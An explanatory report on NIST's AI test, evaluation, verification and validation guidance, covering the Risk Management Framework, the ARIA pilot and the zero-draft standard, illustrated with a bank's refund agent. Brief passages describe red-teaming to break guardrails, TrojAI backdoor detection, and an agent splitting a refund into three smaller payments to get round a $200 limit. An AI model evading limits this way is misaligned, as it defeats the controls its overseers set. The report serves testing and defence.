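# NIST's test, evaluation, verification and validation frameworks for AI agents, and assessments built around an organisation's objectives

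## What test, evaluation, verification and validation mean for AI, up to 2023

Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the work of finding out whether an AI system does what an organisation wants and what harm it causes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce, uses the term throughout its AI guidance, all of which is voluntary. Since 2023 that guidance has grown from one general framework into a collection of frameworks, pilots and drafts. Some of the newer ones deal with AI agents, systems built on an AI model that take a series of actions to reach a goal.

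Suppose a bank is deciding whether to use an agent to handle disputed card payments. A customer writes in that she doesn't recognise a charge of $86. The agent processes her message, looks up the account, checks the charge against the bank's rules on disputes, and then either refunds the money or passes the case to a member of staff. The bank would buy the agent from a software vendor, which pays an AI developer for the model inside it.

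The vendor's brochure might advertise that the agent resolves 94% of cases correctly. The bank also needs to know whether those cases resembled its own, whether an error in the other 6% means that a customer waits an extra day or that a stranger gets her money, and whether the agent will treat the same case the same way next month. Clerks make mistakes too, so before any figure can help the bank decide, it also has to settle how well the agent must perform.

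US bank examiners will ask similar questions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has a framework for examining how banks use AI in customer service, payments and fraud detection. It includes separate components for defined purpose, testing and performance monitoring (OCC, 2026).

### The four terms

People who work on AI use some of these terms inconsistently. A table in NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for a general standard on AI TEVV, is probably the clearest account NIST has given of them. Evaluation is the broad term, testing is one method of evaluating, and verification and validation are evaluations with a particular purpose.

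On this account, an evaluation is a judgement of whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. It can use numbers or qualitative evidence, but the evaluator has to define and document both the criteria and the method. The bank evaluates when it compares three vendors' agents against a written list of needs. It also evaluates when it interviews the staff who take over the agent's unfinished cases to judge, against agreed criteria, whether the notes that come with those cases are useful.

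Testing is much stricter, and means determining one or more measurable characteristics by a specified, repeatable procedure. The bank could run the agent on 500 old disputes that its staff have already settled and count how often it reaches the same outcome. It could also send the agent a thousand messages at once to see how it would handle a busy Monday morning. NIST's own two examples are a score on a fixed dataset and performance under load.

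Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. The contract might require that the agent never refund more than $200 without staff approval, and that it log every action. The vendor checks these requirements partly by testing the agent, and may also have a programmer read the refund tool's code.

Validation concerns the bank's intended use, and an agent can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the specification assumed that each message disputes one charge, but a fair number of the bank's customers list two or three. The agent handles the first charge and closes the case, as specified, and the customer is still out of pocket. Checking the agent against the specification will never find this mistake, because the mistake is in the specification. NIST therefore says that validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's own requirements.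 The vendor can verify its agent alone but needs the bank's help to validate it.

### Why an agent is harder to test than a model

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gives a fuller definition of an agent. Under this definition, an agent takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them by itself to pursue a goal that someone has set. It typically consists of at least one generative model plus scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and some discretion over which actions to take. Larger systems may contain several sub-agents and additional software to coordinate them.

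(The three agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI. A recent executive order directs federal agencies to do so in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports. NIST has changed the wording on web pages about much older work too.)

The difference between the model and the system around it matters a great deal for testing. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. In the bank's agent, the scaffolding sends the model the customer's message and a list of tools. The model produces a request to use one of them, for instance to look up the account. The scaffolding carries out the request and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the agent closes the case or hands it over. Safeguards can be placed anywhere in this loop. The $200 limit could be a line in the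 model's instructions, which the model may not follow, or a check inside the refund tool, which blocks larger amounts whatever the model produces. Two vendors can therefore build agents of very different quality on the same model, and the bank can learn rather little about either agent from a score for the model alone.

It is fairly easy to score a model's exam answers against a key, but harder to score an agent that works through a task in many steps, partly because mistakes add up. Suppose a dispute takes ten steps and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes all ten without a mistake in 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of cases. At 95% per step, the figure drops to about 60%. Real errors are rarely independent. An agent may recover from a slip two steps later, or it may open the wrong account at step one and spoil every later step. So testers can't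 calculate the success rate for the whole task from the success rate for single steps, and have to run the whole task.

To avoid sending real refunds during a test, the bank or the vendor has to build a copy of the bank's systems with invented customers, and reset it after every run so that one test doesn't affect the next. The less realistic the copy is, the less informative the results are. The number of possible routes through a case also grows quickly with the number of steps. If each of the ten steps can turn out in just three ways, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, routes, and any test will cover a small sample of them.

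Evaluators also have to decide what to score. An agent could refund the right amount to the right customer but paste another customer's statement into the email. A test that checks only the final balance would count this as a success. Requiring one approved sequence of steps would cause a different problem, because an agent that found another acceptable route would be marked down. An agent can do harm at any step, before anyone has checked its work. In MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, a news report on a NIST workshop about AI incidents, participants warn that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. The report also notes that a system can be technically secure and still cause harm through wrong outputs or unintended actions.

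Test results for any system need two qualities. One is validity, the degree to which a result supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether its AI system is secure but tests only the model. The findings wouldn't reflect the security of the system because they would leave out the infrastructure around the model. In the bank's case, the model might never reveal account details, whatever the prompt, while the lookup tool returns them to anyone who can reach it over the network.

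Test reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when someone repeats it under the same conditions. Suppose the bank asks a reviewer to read 100 finished conversations and mark each one as fair or unfair to the customer. She passes 82. A month later she gets the same 100 conversations, without her earlier marks, and passes 61. The agent can't have caused the change, because the conversations are identical. The bank should probably ignore a ten-point gap between two vendors' agents if it is based on her marks. A reliable test can still be invalid. The number of cases closed per hour is easy to count consistently, but it doesn't measure whether the agent closed them correctly.

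### NIST and the measurement of AI before 2023

NIST runs evaluations and writes standards and guidelines that others can choose to adopt. Its AI guidance is voluntary, but other institutions can require organisations to follow it. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026), a legal commentary on a different NIST draft, notes that NIST's security publications have been turning into regulatory expectations for more than a decade. Federal contractors, for example, have to implement NIST's catalogue of security controls. A bank that ignores NIST's AI guidance could later be required to follow it under a contract.

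NIST began measuring AI in the late 1960s, with systems that identify fingerprints automatically. *AI measurement and evaluation*, its current web page, reports hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems since then. The evaluations cover speech, language processing, information retrieval, computer vision and robotics, among other areas. NIST usually chooses a property, fixes a metric and a method for measuring it, applies the method to real systems and publishes the results with the data. In one series, TrojAI, research teams submit software for detecting hidden malicious behaviour in AI models, and NIST scores it on data that it withholds from the teams.

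This approach works well when everyone agrees on the task. NIST's evaluations mostly measured accuracy and how well it held up under noise or unfamiliar data, with exceptions such as a 2019 study of how the performance of face recognition algorithms differed between demographic groups. But a bank can't learn from a shared dataset whether an agent suits its own customers and tolerance for mistakes.

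In June 2021 a team at NIST circulated a draft plan, *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation*, ahead of a workshop. It opens by saying that organisations had deployed AI in consequential settings, often without effectively measuring crucial properties, and in several cases had paid to deploy systems that they abandoned when problems appeared. The team didn't believe that anyone could develop a single meaningful evaluation, metric or method "to measure all of AI as we currently know it", because AI has too many applications in too many settings, and any one system has several properties that someone might want to measure. They added that even with great effort NIST couldn't deal with each application and setting individually, so it would work on the fundamentals of measurement and build evaluations where the need was greatest.

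That leaves most of the fitting to whoever uses the system. The planners' 2021 glossary also defined evaluation more narrowly than NIST later did, as a formally defined and self-contained set of experiments with data, metrics and analysis. By 2025 the definition had widened to include qualitative judgements. The bank's interviews with its staff would hardly have counted as evaluation under the 2021 wording.

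### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress had meanwhile directed NIST, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, to produce something more general than evaluations of particular technologies. In January 2023, NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a guide for any organisation that designs, deploys or uses AI, in any sector. Its definition of an AI system covers machine-based systems that generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives, with varying levels of autonomy. This includes agents, although the definition centres on outputs, while the 2026 definition of an agent centres on actions.

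In the framework, risk combines how likely an event is with how large its consequences would be. Negative impacts, or harms, can fall on individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment, so the bank has to consider more than its own losses. It also has to consider harm to a customer who is wrongly denied a refund, or to someone who has never dealt with the agent but whose account details it leaks.

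NIST divides the work into four functions.

- Govern covers the organisation itself: policies, who is responsible for what, training, and a process for matching the effort to the organisation's tolerance for risk.
- Map establishes the context of a particular system. The organisation documents the system's purpose, its own goals for the technology, who will use it and where, and the possible benefits and harms. At the end it should know enough for a first decision on whether to go ahead at all.
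- Measure is the analysis and tracking of the risks that came up under Map.
- Manage turns the measurements into decisions. In its first subcategory NIST asks for a determination of whether the system "achieves its intended purposes and stated objectives" and whether development or deployment should proceed.

Most users would start with Govern and then move to Map, but NIST doesn't require an order and expects organisations to revisit each function as the system and its surroundings change.

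TEVV applies throughout a system's life. During design it means checking assumptions about the data and the intended setting. During development it means validating the model, and at deployment it means validating the whole system in production. After that it includes monitoring, tracking incidents and a process for correcting problems. The bank would become involved late, after the AI developer and the vendor had done the early work. NIST acknowledges that a developer may not be open about the risk measures it used, or may have used measures that don't match those of the organisation deploying the system. NIST also recommends that the people who verify and validate should ideally be different from those who test and evaluate. That advice is hard to reconcile with the 2025 table, in which verification and validation are themselves evaluations. The sensible part of it is independence, which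 NIST explains more simply under Measure, where it recommends that people other than the system's front-line developers take part in regular assessments.

Measure has four categories and 22 subcategories, 13 of them in the category on evaluating systems for trustworthiness. NIST wants organisations to start with the most significant risks and to document any they won't or can't measure. The request for documentation is one of the more useful in the framework, since unmeasured risks otherwise tend to go unrecorded.

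NIST asks for quantitative or qualitative measurements of performance, with a record of the test sets, metrics and tools used. The results should include some measure of uncertainty. Accuracy alone isn't enough, so NIST also wants the organisation to consider false positives and false negatives, which for the bank means counting wrongful refunds separately from wrongful refusals. The organisation also has to demonstrate that the system is "valid and reliable". Reliability here means the system's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. This differs from test reliability, which means that scores are repeatable, so an unreliable agent can get the same bad score each time it is tested.

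The organisation should demonstrate performance in conditions similar to those of deployment, document how far the results generalise beyond the conditions in which the system was developed, and keep monitoring the system in production. The vendor's 94% would not meet the first of these recommendations if it was measured at another bank with different customers and rules.

Much of the rest concerns negative impacts. The organisation has to show that the remaining risk is within its tolerance and that the system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. For the agent, failing safely might mean passing an unclear case to a person without moving any money. Security, privacy, fairness and environmental impact each have their own subcategory. NIST also asks organisations to give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal outcomes,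 and to incorporate those reports into their metrics. In another subcategory, it asks organisations to evaluate whether their TEVV metrics and processes work.

None of the 22 subcategories contains a number. NIST doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance, and it leaves the choice of metrics and threshold values to human judgement. Where two desirable properties conflict, measurement can reveal the trade-off, but the organisation has to decide which property to favour. It can also choose which subcategories to apply. NIST does say that development and deployment should cease when a system presents unacceptable risk, for instance when severe harm is already occurring, but the organisation has to judge when that point has been reached. A bank that tolerates one wrongful refund in a hundred and a bank that tolerates one in ten thousand could both follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about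 the same agent.

This was probably unavoidable given the 2021 planning statement. NIST acknowledged that in 2023 there was no consensus on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness. Metrics can be too simple, or people can game them, and laboratory results may differ from what happens in operation. The bank badly wants a comparison with human performance, but this is difficult to do systematically because AI systems carry out tasks differently from people. NIST also hadn't established that the framework itself improves anything, and left evaluations of its effectiveness for future work.

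NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page had a notice in June 2026 that version 1.0 was "being revised", and the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) had a similar one in August. NIST appears not to have published a revised version by early December 2026. The category under Govern on workforce diversity looks likely to be removed. The requests about performance, safety and security may well survive, because they don't depend on any of the three subjects. NIST has also added to the framework, with a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

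## The ARIA pilot: testing AI applications with people, 2024–2025

In the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asked organisations to measure the harm their AI systems might do, but didn't give them methods for doing so. In May 2024 it launched a research programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), to develop such methods, and presented it as a way to put the framework's Measure function into practice. Reva Schwartz, who led the programme, said that measuring impacts "is about more than how well a model functions in a laboratory setting".

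At the time, developers mostly judged models by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, call this kind of testing invaluable while a model is in development but object to using it to estimate risk. A benchmark tests only the model, whereas harm often arises from what people do with a whole application. Scores can also be too high because the model saw the test questions, or similar ones, during training. An application can also cause harm even when it does its job well.

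A bad output has an effect only if someone is exposed to it, makes sense of it and acts on it. Suppose the bank's agent tells a customer that she has a year to dispute a charge, when she has 60 days. She may lose her money if she believes the agent and waits, but no harm is done if she files the dispute that afternoon anyway. A benchmark would count both cases as the same wrong answer.

### Three scenarios

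NIST tried out its approach in a pilot, ARIA 0.1, and published the results as NIST AI 700-2 in November 2025. Five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) restricted the pilot to large language models that hold a text conversation in English. Each developer tuned its application to at least one of three scenarios.

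The scenarios are stand-ins for risks that NIST couldn't easily test directly. It ruled out using anyone's personal data, for example.

- In TV Spoilers, the application discusses a television series without giving away the plot. The spoilers stand in for privileged information, such as private data or instructions for making something dangerous.
- In Meal Planner, it suggests food that fits a user's diet, allergies and preferences. The risk under study is that a system serves some groups of users worse than others.
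- In Pathfinder, it gives travel advice. Here the risk is that a system states false information with confidence.

Each ARIA scenario has guardrails that specify both what the application must withhold and what it must provide. An application that refused to discuss a series would violate its guardrails, as would one that revealed the ending. The same rule makes sense for the bank, because an agent that refused every refund would never pay a stranger by mistake but would be useless to customers.

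NIST hoped that methods developed on the stand-ins would carry over to the real risks. The pilot didn't test whether they do, and there is some reason to doubt it. The plots of famous series appear throughout the text that language models learn from, so the application has to hold back something that is already in the model. A bank's customer records are in a database, and the bank can block the agent's access to every record except the one it needs. An application that leaks spoilers might therefore be quite safe with account details.

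### Model testing, red teaming and field testing

NIST planned to put every application through three levels of testing. In model testing, an engineer runs a script of fixed prompts to check that the application has the capabilities and guardrails its developer claims. NIST (2025) used only 16 prompts across the three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, a user who has reached season 4 of *Friends* asks for the plot and then about Chandler's love interests. In Meal Planner, eight prompts ask about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a vegetarian guest, a budget of $50 or a patient with coeliac disease.

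In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail. The ARIA testers had instructions to break the guardrails in either direction, for example by getting the travel application to provide a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises AI evaluations, ran the exercise online in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the US could take part, and 457 people enrolled (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*).

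Kennedy and colleagues opened the exercise to the public because they think a developer's own red team will miss things. Its members may know too much about the system, come from too few backgrounds, and look only for the kinds of harm on the developer's list. This seems plausible, though the pilot didn't include a company team for comparison. The organisers also drew on the 30 highest scorers for a second, in-person exercise. The report on that exercise never came out, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

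Field testing covers ordinary use. A tester first chats with an application on any topic to get used to it. She then receives a goal, such as planning a meal around her own dietary restrictions, and continues until she feels she has the information she needs. Afterwards she rates how helpful, accurate and complete the information was, and says whether any of it conflicted with her restrictions and how likely she is to cook the meal. The last question comes closest to the effects that ARIA was set up to study, although people don't always do what they say they will.

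ML Strategies, a consulting firm, quotes NIST's reasons for using all three levels. Model testing can't account for what people expect from an application or how they interpret its output, and red teaming gives no direct evidence about regular use. Field testing with a small group of ordinary users will usually miss rare failures. If an application fails in one conversation out of a hundred, there is an 83% chance that 19 conversations will all go well (0.99¹⁹). The pilot's field-testing scores rest on the answers of 19 people. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues expected thousands of field testers and hundreds of red teamers once the programme was fully running.

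### What the annotators looked for

After testing, trained annotators reviewed the conversations and answered set questions about each one, such as whether the application worked as claimed, whether the information was out of date, and whether the application violated a guardrail. Seven annotators produced 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues, but they covered some topics far more thoroughly than others, with 964 annotations on risk and only 62 on how the conversation unfolded.

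Annotators found the question about guardrails hard to answer. They reached it 741 times, after a broader question that led to it, and couldn't tell whether there was a violation in 111 cases (15%). They found a violation in 185 cases and none in 445, so 29% of the decided answers were violations. NIST also gives a smaller count that it calls calibrated, presumably because it had first made the annotators' use of the question more consistent. In that count, 49 of 267 answers (18%) were violations. Both rates describe the same applications, so an organisation that sets a limit on guardrail violations should also decide in advance how to count them.

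### The Contextual Robustness Index

NIST combined all these answers in a measurement instrument called the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). Contextual robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance in a variety of real-world settings. CoRIx uses measurement trees, which *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) defines mathematically. The leaves at the bottom of a tree are the raw data. Each point above them summarises the points directly below it by a rule the designer chooses, and the single point at the top summarises the whole tree.

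An example from Greenberg and colleagues shows how the rule for combining data points can change the result. Four data points are grouped into two pairs, (1, 3) and (2, 2). Averaging at each level gives 2 for both pairs and 2 at the top. Taking the maximum gives 3 and 2 for the pairs, and 3 at the top. Neither result is wrong, and a tree lets readers see which rule the designer used and examine the values beneath the final number.

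In CoRIx, the leaves are individual answers from annotators and testers, converted to a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher values mean more risk. The published scores suggest that the conversion is a linear rescaling. A rating of 6 on a seven-point scale from unhelpful to helpful would become (7 − 6)/6 × 10, or 1.67, which matches the field testers' score for two of the three applications in the published examples. NIST then combines all the answers to each question, then the questions from each source (the annotators or the testers), then the two sources within each level of testing, and finally the three levels. It mostly uses averages, with medians for some of the field-testing scores and the maximum for the last step.

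Readers can work through the published tree for what NIST calls Application C, a fine-tuned open-source model used for Meal Planner, starting from the question scores. The model testing scores come only from annotators, because the engineer who ran the script didn't fill in a questionnaire.

| What annotators judged in model testing | Risk score, 0–10 |
|---|---|
| Did not operate as claimed | 9.00 |
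| Response did not reflect the query | 7.00 |
| Guardrail violation | 5.33 |
| Out-of-date information | 4.24 |
| User dissatisfaction | 5.95 |
| **Average** | **6.30** |

For red teaming, eight scores from annotators average 3.74. Two scores from the testers' questionnaires, 1.89 for successful attacks and 4.20 for irrelevant information, average 3.05. The mean of these two averages is 3.39.

For field testing, the seven annotator scores average 3.56. The five tester scores are 1.67, 1.67, 2.03, 3.33 and 3.59, and NIST takes their median, 2.03. The field testing score is the average of 3.56 and 2.03, which rounds to 2.80. The top-level value is 6.30, the largest of 6.30, 3.39 and 2.80.

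That number is a risk score for what NIST calls validity and reliability. Validity here means how far the application's output met the requirements of its intended use, so it is closer to validation than to the validity of a test result. The score is not a probability, and NIST sets no threshold above which an application fails. Greenberg and colleagues describe both 4.29 and 6.30 as moderate.

Taking the maximum is cautious because good results at two levels can't offset a bad result at the third. If NIST had averaged the three levels instead, Application C would have scored 4.16. But the maximum is also sensitive to noise, because a high score at one level, even if due to chance, sets the result. It also doesn't reflect improvements at the other levels, so the developer could halve the risk that field testers encounter and the maximum would stay at 6.30.

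### Where the levels disagreed

NIST published example trees for three pairs of application and task, and each has its highest score at a different level of testing.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Top value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

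Readers can compare the columns with some caution, but not the rows, because each row covers a different model on a different task. Greenberg and colleagues also note that the scores don't yet include a measure of uncertainty.

Application A looked nearly faultless in model testing, where annotators gave it the best possible score on three of the five questions, including whether it worked as claimed. It did worse in red teaming and field testing, and annotators recorded guardrail violations in both. Scripted model testing alone would probably have given too optimistic a picture of the application.

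Application C did worst on the script and best with ordinary users. Greenberg and colleagues say the users may have missed problems that the annotators spotted, the model may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble what people really ask. They add that the high scores came from small samples. The prompts give some support to the third explanation. Several are follow-ups, such as a remark that the user expected cheese among the ingredients, and make little sense outside a conversation. If the engineer sent each one separately, Application C may have scored badly on prompts that no real user would send that way.

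The result for Application B is the most fragile. Its top value, 4.29, comes from field testing, where the testers' five scores for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0. NIST used the median, 5.00, which is the middle of the scale. If it had averaged the scores, as it did with the red teamers' answers, the result would have been 3.33, and field testing would have scored 3.46 overall. The top value would then have been 3.55, from red teaming.

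The levels also use different sets of questions, which makes their scores harder to compare. Annotators answered five of the same questions at all three levels. On those five, Application B averages 2.29 in model testing, 3.74 in red teaming and 2.88 in field testing, so red teaming is again the worst. Applications A and C keep the same order as in the published scores. This evidence seems to give fairly solid support to the finding that scripted prompts and real people can produce very different results. However, the finding that Application B did worst with ordinary users depends on how NIST calculated the scores.

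Annotators and testers disagreed within a level as well. Application B's field-testing score of zero for spoilers means that the typical tester strongly disagreed that the application had revealed any. Annotators who read the field-testing conversations scored guardrail violations at 3.26. Part of the gap may be due to information that the application wrongly withheld, which also counts as a violation. But a person who hasn't seen a series would struggle to recognise a spoiler, just as a bank customer would struggle to notice that an agent has misquoted the bank's rules. Questionnaires are good evidence of whether people were satisfied, but much weaker evidence of whether they got correct information.

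### Limits of the pilot

NIST plans to explore weighting the questions, and Application C's red-teaming score illustrates why. The annotators' eight scores and the testers' two scores each make up half of the total. The testers' report of how many attacks succeeded therefore counts for a quarter of the red-teaming score, while the annotators' judgement on guardrail violations counts for a sixteenth, even though the purpose of the exercise was to break the guardrails. These weights result from the number of questions in each group, not from a decision about which questions matter most.

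Some questions hardly distinguished the applications. For low-value information in field testing, the three scores were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42. The question, or the way the annotators applied it, probably wasn't sensitive enough, though three different models on three different tasks could be equally long-winded. Such scores raise every application's result by about the same amount.

After the testing was over, NIST decided which questions should count towards validity and reliability. It intends to decide this at the design stage in future. An organisation assessing AI against its own objectives would also do better to choose its measures before testing, since it is tempting to pick the ones that look good afterwards. The field-testing questionnaire also asked how likely people were to cook the meal or take the trip, but those answers don't appear among the inputs to the published trees, so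 the headline number leaves out some of the evidence the pilot collected about consequences.

NIST wants to add measures of uncertainty and cover a wider range of settings. Greenberg and colleagues think that, until then, the trees are better for describing one system than for comparing several. Better statistics wouldn't fully solve the comparison problem, because under their definition one tree ranks below another only if it scores the same or lower at every point. If the bank tests two vendors' agents, and one holds up better against attackers while the other is better with ordinary customers, neither tree ranks below the other. Greenberg and colleagues also leave the formal validation of CoRIx to future work, so there isn't yet evidence that a low score predicts fewer problems after deployment.

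### What carries over to agents

The applications in the pilot produced only text and didn't have to carry out tasks with tools, so the pilot provides no direct evidence about how well these methods work on agents. When an application suggested a bad recipe, a person still had to decide whether to cook it, but the bank's agent sends the refund itself.

The three levels would still be useful to the bank. It could run a script of old disputes, invite people to try to talk the agent into refunds they aren't owed, and ask a group of customers to use it on a copy of the bank's systems. The evidence would have to change, though. A customer can report that the agent was polite and closed her case, but neither she nor an annotator who reads only the conversation would know if it had also opened someone else's account. Annotators would need the log of every action and the account balances before and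 after. The bank would also have to include its own staff as testers, because they take over the cases the agent can't finish.

Greenberg and colleagues say that a tree could include measurements from agents. The bank could add a branch for actions, but averaging the scores could hide a serious harm. If the branch had ten questions, and the agent scored 10 for paying strangers and 1 for everything else, the average would be 1.9, which would make the agent look very safe. The bank could avoid this by taking the maximum for serious harms and using averages only for matters such as tone.

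Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, has said that future versions will let agencies and industries fit the scores to their own tolerance for risk, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. NIST doesn't seem to have run another round of ARIA by early December 2026. In June 2026, its resource page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, listed material only for ARIA 0.1. The newest entry on NIST's *Search Publications by* page for Razvan Amironesei, one of the pilot's authors, is the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* of 18 September 2026, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

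## NIST's outline for a general standard, July 2025

While NIST was still working on the results of the ARIA pilot, it began to plan a standard that any organisation could use to design its own TEVV. The outline for that standard, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), is 17 pages of mostly bullet points and contains the table that defines the four terms. It concentrates on how an organisation can get from its objectives to a choice of methods, and on why this is difficult with AI. NIST doesn't intend to recommend particular methods in the standard, because it thinks the field is changing too fast.

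### The zero draft process

ISO and IEC are international bodies that publish technical standards, which experts from national committees agree on by consensus. NIST had heard complaints that this process takes too long for AI standards and that too few kinds of people help to write them. Fixing both problems at once is hard because consulting more people usually takes more time.

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project in which it does much of the consultation and drafting before the formal standards process starts. It proposes topics, publishes an outline, collects comments, publishes a draft and revises it after further comments. This produces a "zero draft", which is thorough enough for a standards committee to start from. NIST proposed four topics and chose two, TEVV and the public documentation of AI models and datasets. The other two were a map of AI system designs and terms, and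 measures such as watermarks for AI-generated content.

NIST plans to hand the TEVV draft to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft as a new project and SC 42 accepts it, SC 42's members can then change the text through their usual consensus process. NIST doesn't expect to maintain the document and will have no more influence over it than a typical contributor. The bank therefore can't assume that anything it likes in NIST's draft will be in the final standard.

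### From objectives to methods

Clause 5 of the outline covers what an organisation needs to have in place. NIST wants the organisation to start with its objectives, derive requirements from them, build processes that give consistent results over several assessments, and only then choose evaluation methods.

Suppose the bank's objective is that customers get back the money they are owed and nobody else gets any. This is too vague to test, so the bank derives requirements from it. The agent must reach the same outcome as experienced staff in at least 95% of disputes and pay the wrong person in fewer than one case in 1,000. NIST recommends taking input from interested parties at this stage, which for the bank would include the staff who settle disputes now. The typical areas of concern it lists are security, functional safety (such as preventing injuries), misuse, privacy, quality, and performance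 and efficiency.

Next the bank needs processes for choosing the sample of cases and deciding what happens when two reviewers disagree, and somebody with the authority to delay the launch if the results are bad. NIST also wants assessors to have enough resources, support and independence. The bank can then choose its methods, such as replaying old disputes for the first requirement and reviewing payment logs for the second.

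Budgets and technical limits affect every step, and may force the bank to revisit earlier ones. To be 95% confident that fewer than one case in 1,000 leads to a payment to the wrong person, the bank would need to review about 3,000 randomly chosen cases and find no such payment, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. At ten minutes per case, that would take 500 hours. For a limit of one in 100, it would need only about 300 cases and 50 hours. The bank could pay for the extra hours or accept the weaker requirement. It could also have the vendor change the refund tool so that money can go only to the card that paid the disputed charge. Having a programmer check that rule would cost much less than having a reviewer read 3,000 cases.

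NIST also tells organisations to consider "ontological and epistemological questions" when they settle on objectives and methods. The American College of Radiology (2025) asked what this meant. Put simply, an organisation should ask what sort of thing it is trying to measure and what would count as evidence of it. The bank might want the agent to treat customers fairly. If fairness is a property of each conversation, a reviewer can judge it by reading conversations one at a time. But if fairness means that similar customers get similar outcomes, the reviewer could read every conversation and still not notice that the agent refuses one group twice as often as another.

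NIST plans two appendices to make this more concrete. The first would contain worked examples that vary by the system's use and maturity, the organisation's requirements, the legal environment and the assessor's place in the supply chain. Each example would follow an assessment from governance through to the response to its findings. Among other things, it would apply the V-model, a software engineering scheme that pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing, to AI. The second would be a catalogue of methods, listing each one's inputs, outputs, strengths and weaknesses. Both are still only lists of headings, so the outline has no example of an organisation following the path. A bank would probably find the worked examples most useful.

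### Why AI is hard to evaluate

NIST attributes much of the difficulty to complexity in an AI system's components, in how people assemble them, and in how the components interact with each other and with people. The outline doesn't discuss agents separately, but all of this applies to them to some extent.

The core component of many AI systems is a model whose behaviour nobody can readily analyse. The model's training data may be unavailable or too extensive to review. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, generally isn't achievable for large models. So neither the bank nor the vendor could prove that the model will never request a $5,000 refund.

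An agent has one advantage here over a chatbot, because its tools are ordinary software. A limit inside the refund tool would block a payment even if the agent tried to make it, so it makes sense to put as many requirements as possible into the tools, where programmers can check them. This won't help with matters of judgement, such as whether a customer's story is plausible.

**Technology stacks and supply chains.** Engineers usually manage complexity by testing the parts of a system separately and then together. NIST thinks this is harder with AI because a model's unpredictable behaviour makes its effect on the surrounding software difficult to work out. Suppose the refund tool blocks any payment above $200 and passes every test of that rule. A customer disputes a $450 charge, and the agent sends her three refunds of $150. The tool has worked as designed, but no employee has approved the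 $450. A programmer could easily block this route once somebody had thought of it, but NIST warns that organisations have finite time and money for testing such combinations.

Knowledge is also spread across the supply chain. The AI developer understands the model but not how the bank will use it, while the bank knows its customers and rules but can't see inside the model. If the agent's vendor replaces the model with a newer one, the bank's test results will describe a system it no longer uses, so its contract should probably require notice of any change and time to repeat the tests.

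The parts of many AI systems influence each other in several directions, so the systems don't divide neatly into layers. People who use a system add further interactions, and NIST warns that a system that appears to work well in an evaluation may do worse when people interact with it differently. The gap between results from scripted prompts and from human testers in the ARIA pilot fits this warning.

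It probably applies to agents more than to any other kind of AI system, because an agent changes its surroundings as it works. Customers may learn which phrases lead to a refund and share them online. Staff who find the agent's notes accurate for a month may stop checking them. The bank wouldn't discover this by replaying 500 old disputes, because those customers were writing to human clerks. For such problems, NIST suggests adapting methods from psychology, anthropology and other social sciences, though it notes that they are usually less precise.

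Some requirements can't be turned into testable criteria. The bank may want the agent to be respectful, for example. NIST says that an organisation can leave such a concept abstract and ask users about it in a survey, though the results will be less precise and reliable. Alternatively, it can narrow the concept to something countable, such as whether the agent apologises for a delay. The count will be more repeatable but a much poorer measure of respect. NIST adds that TEVV may never fully settle some heavily debated matters, including some questions about ethical behaviour.

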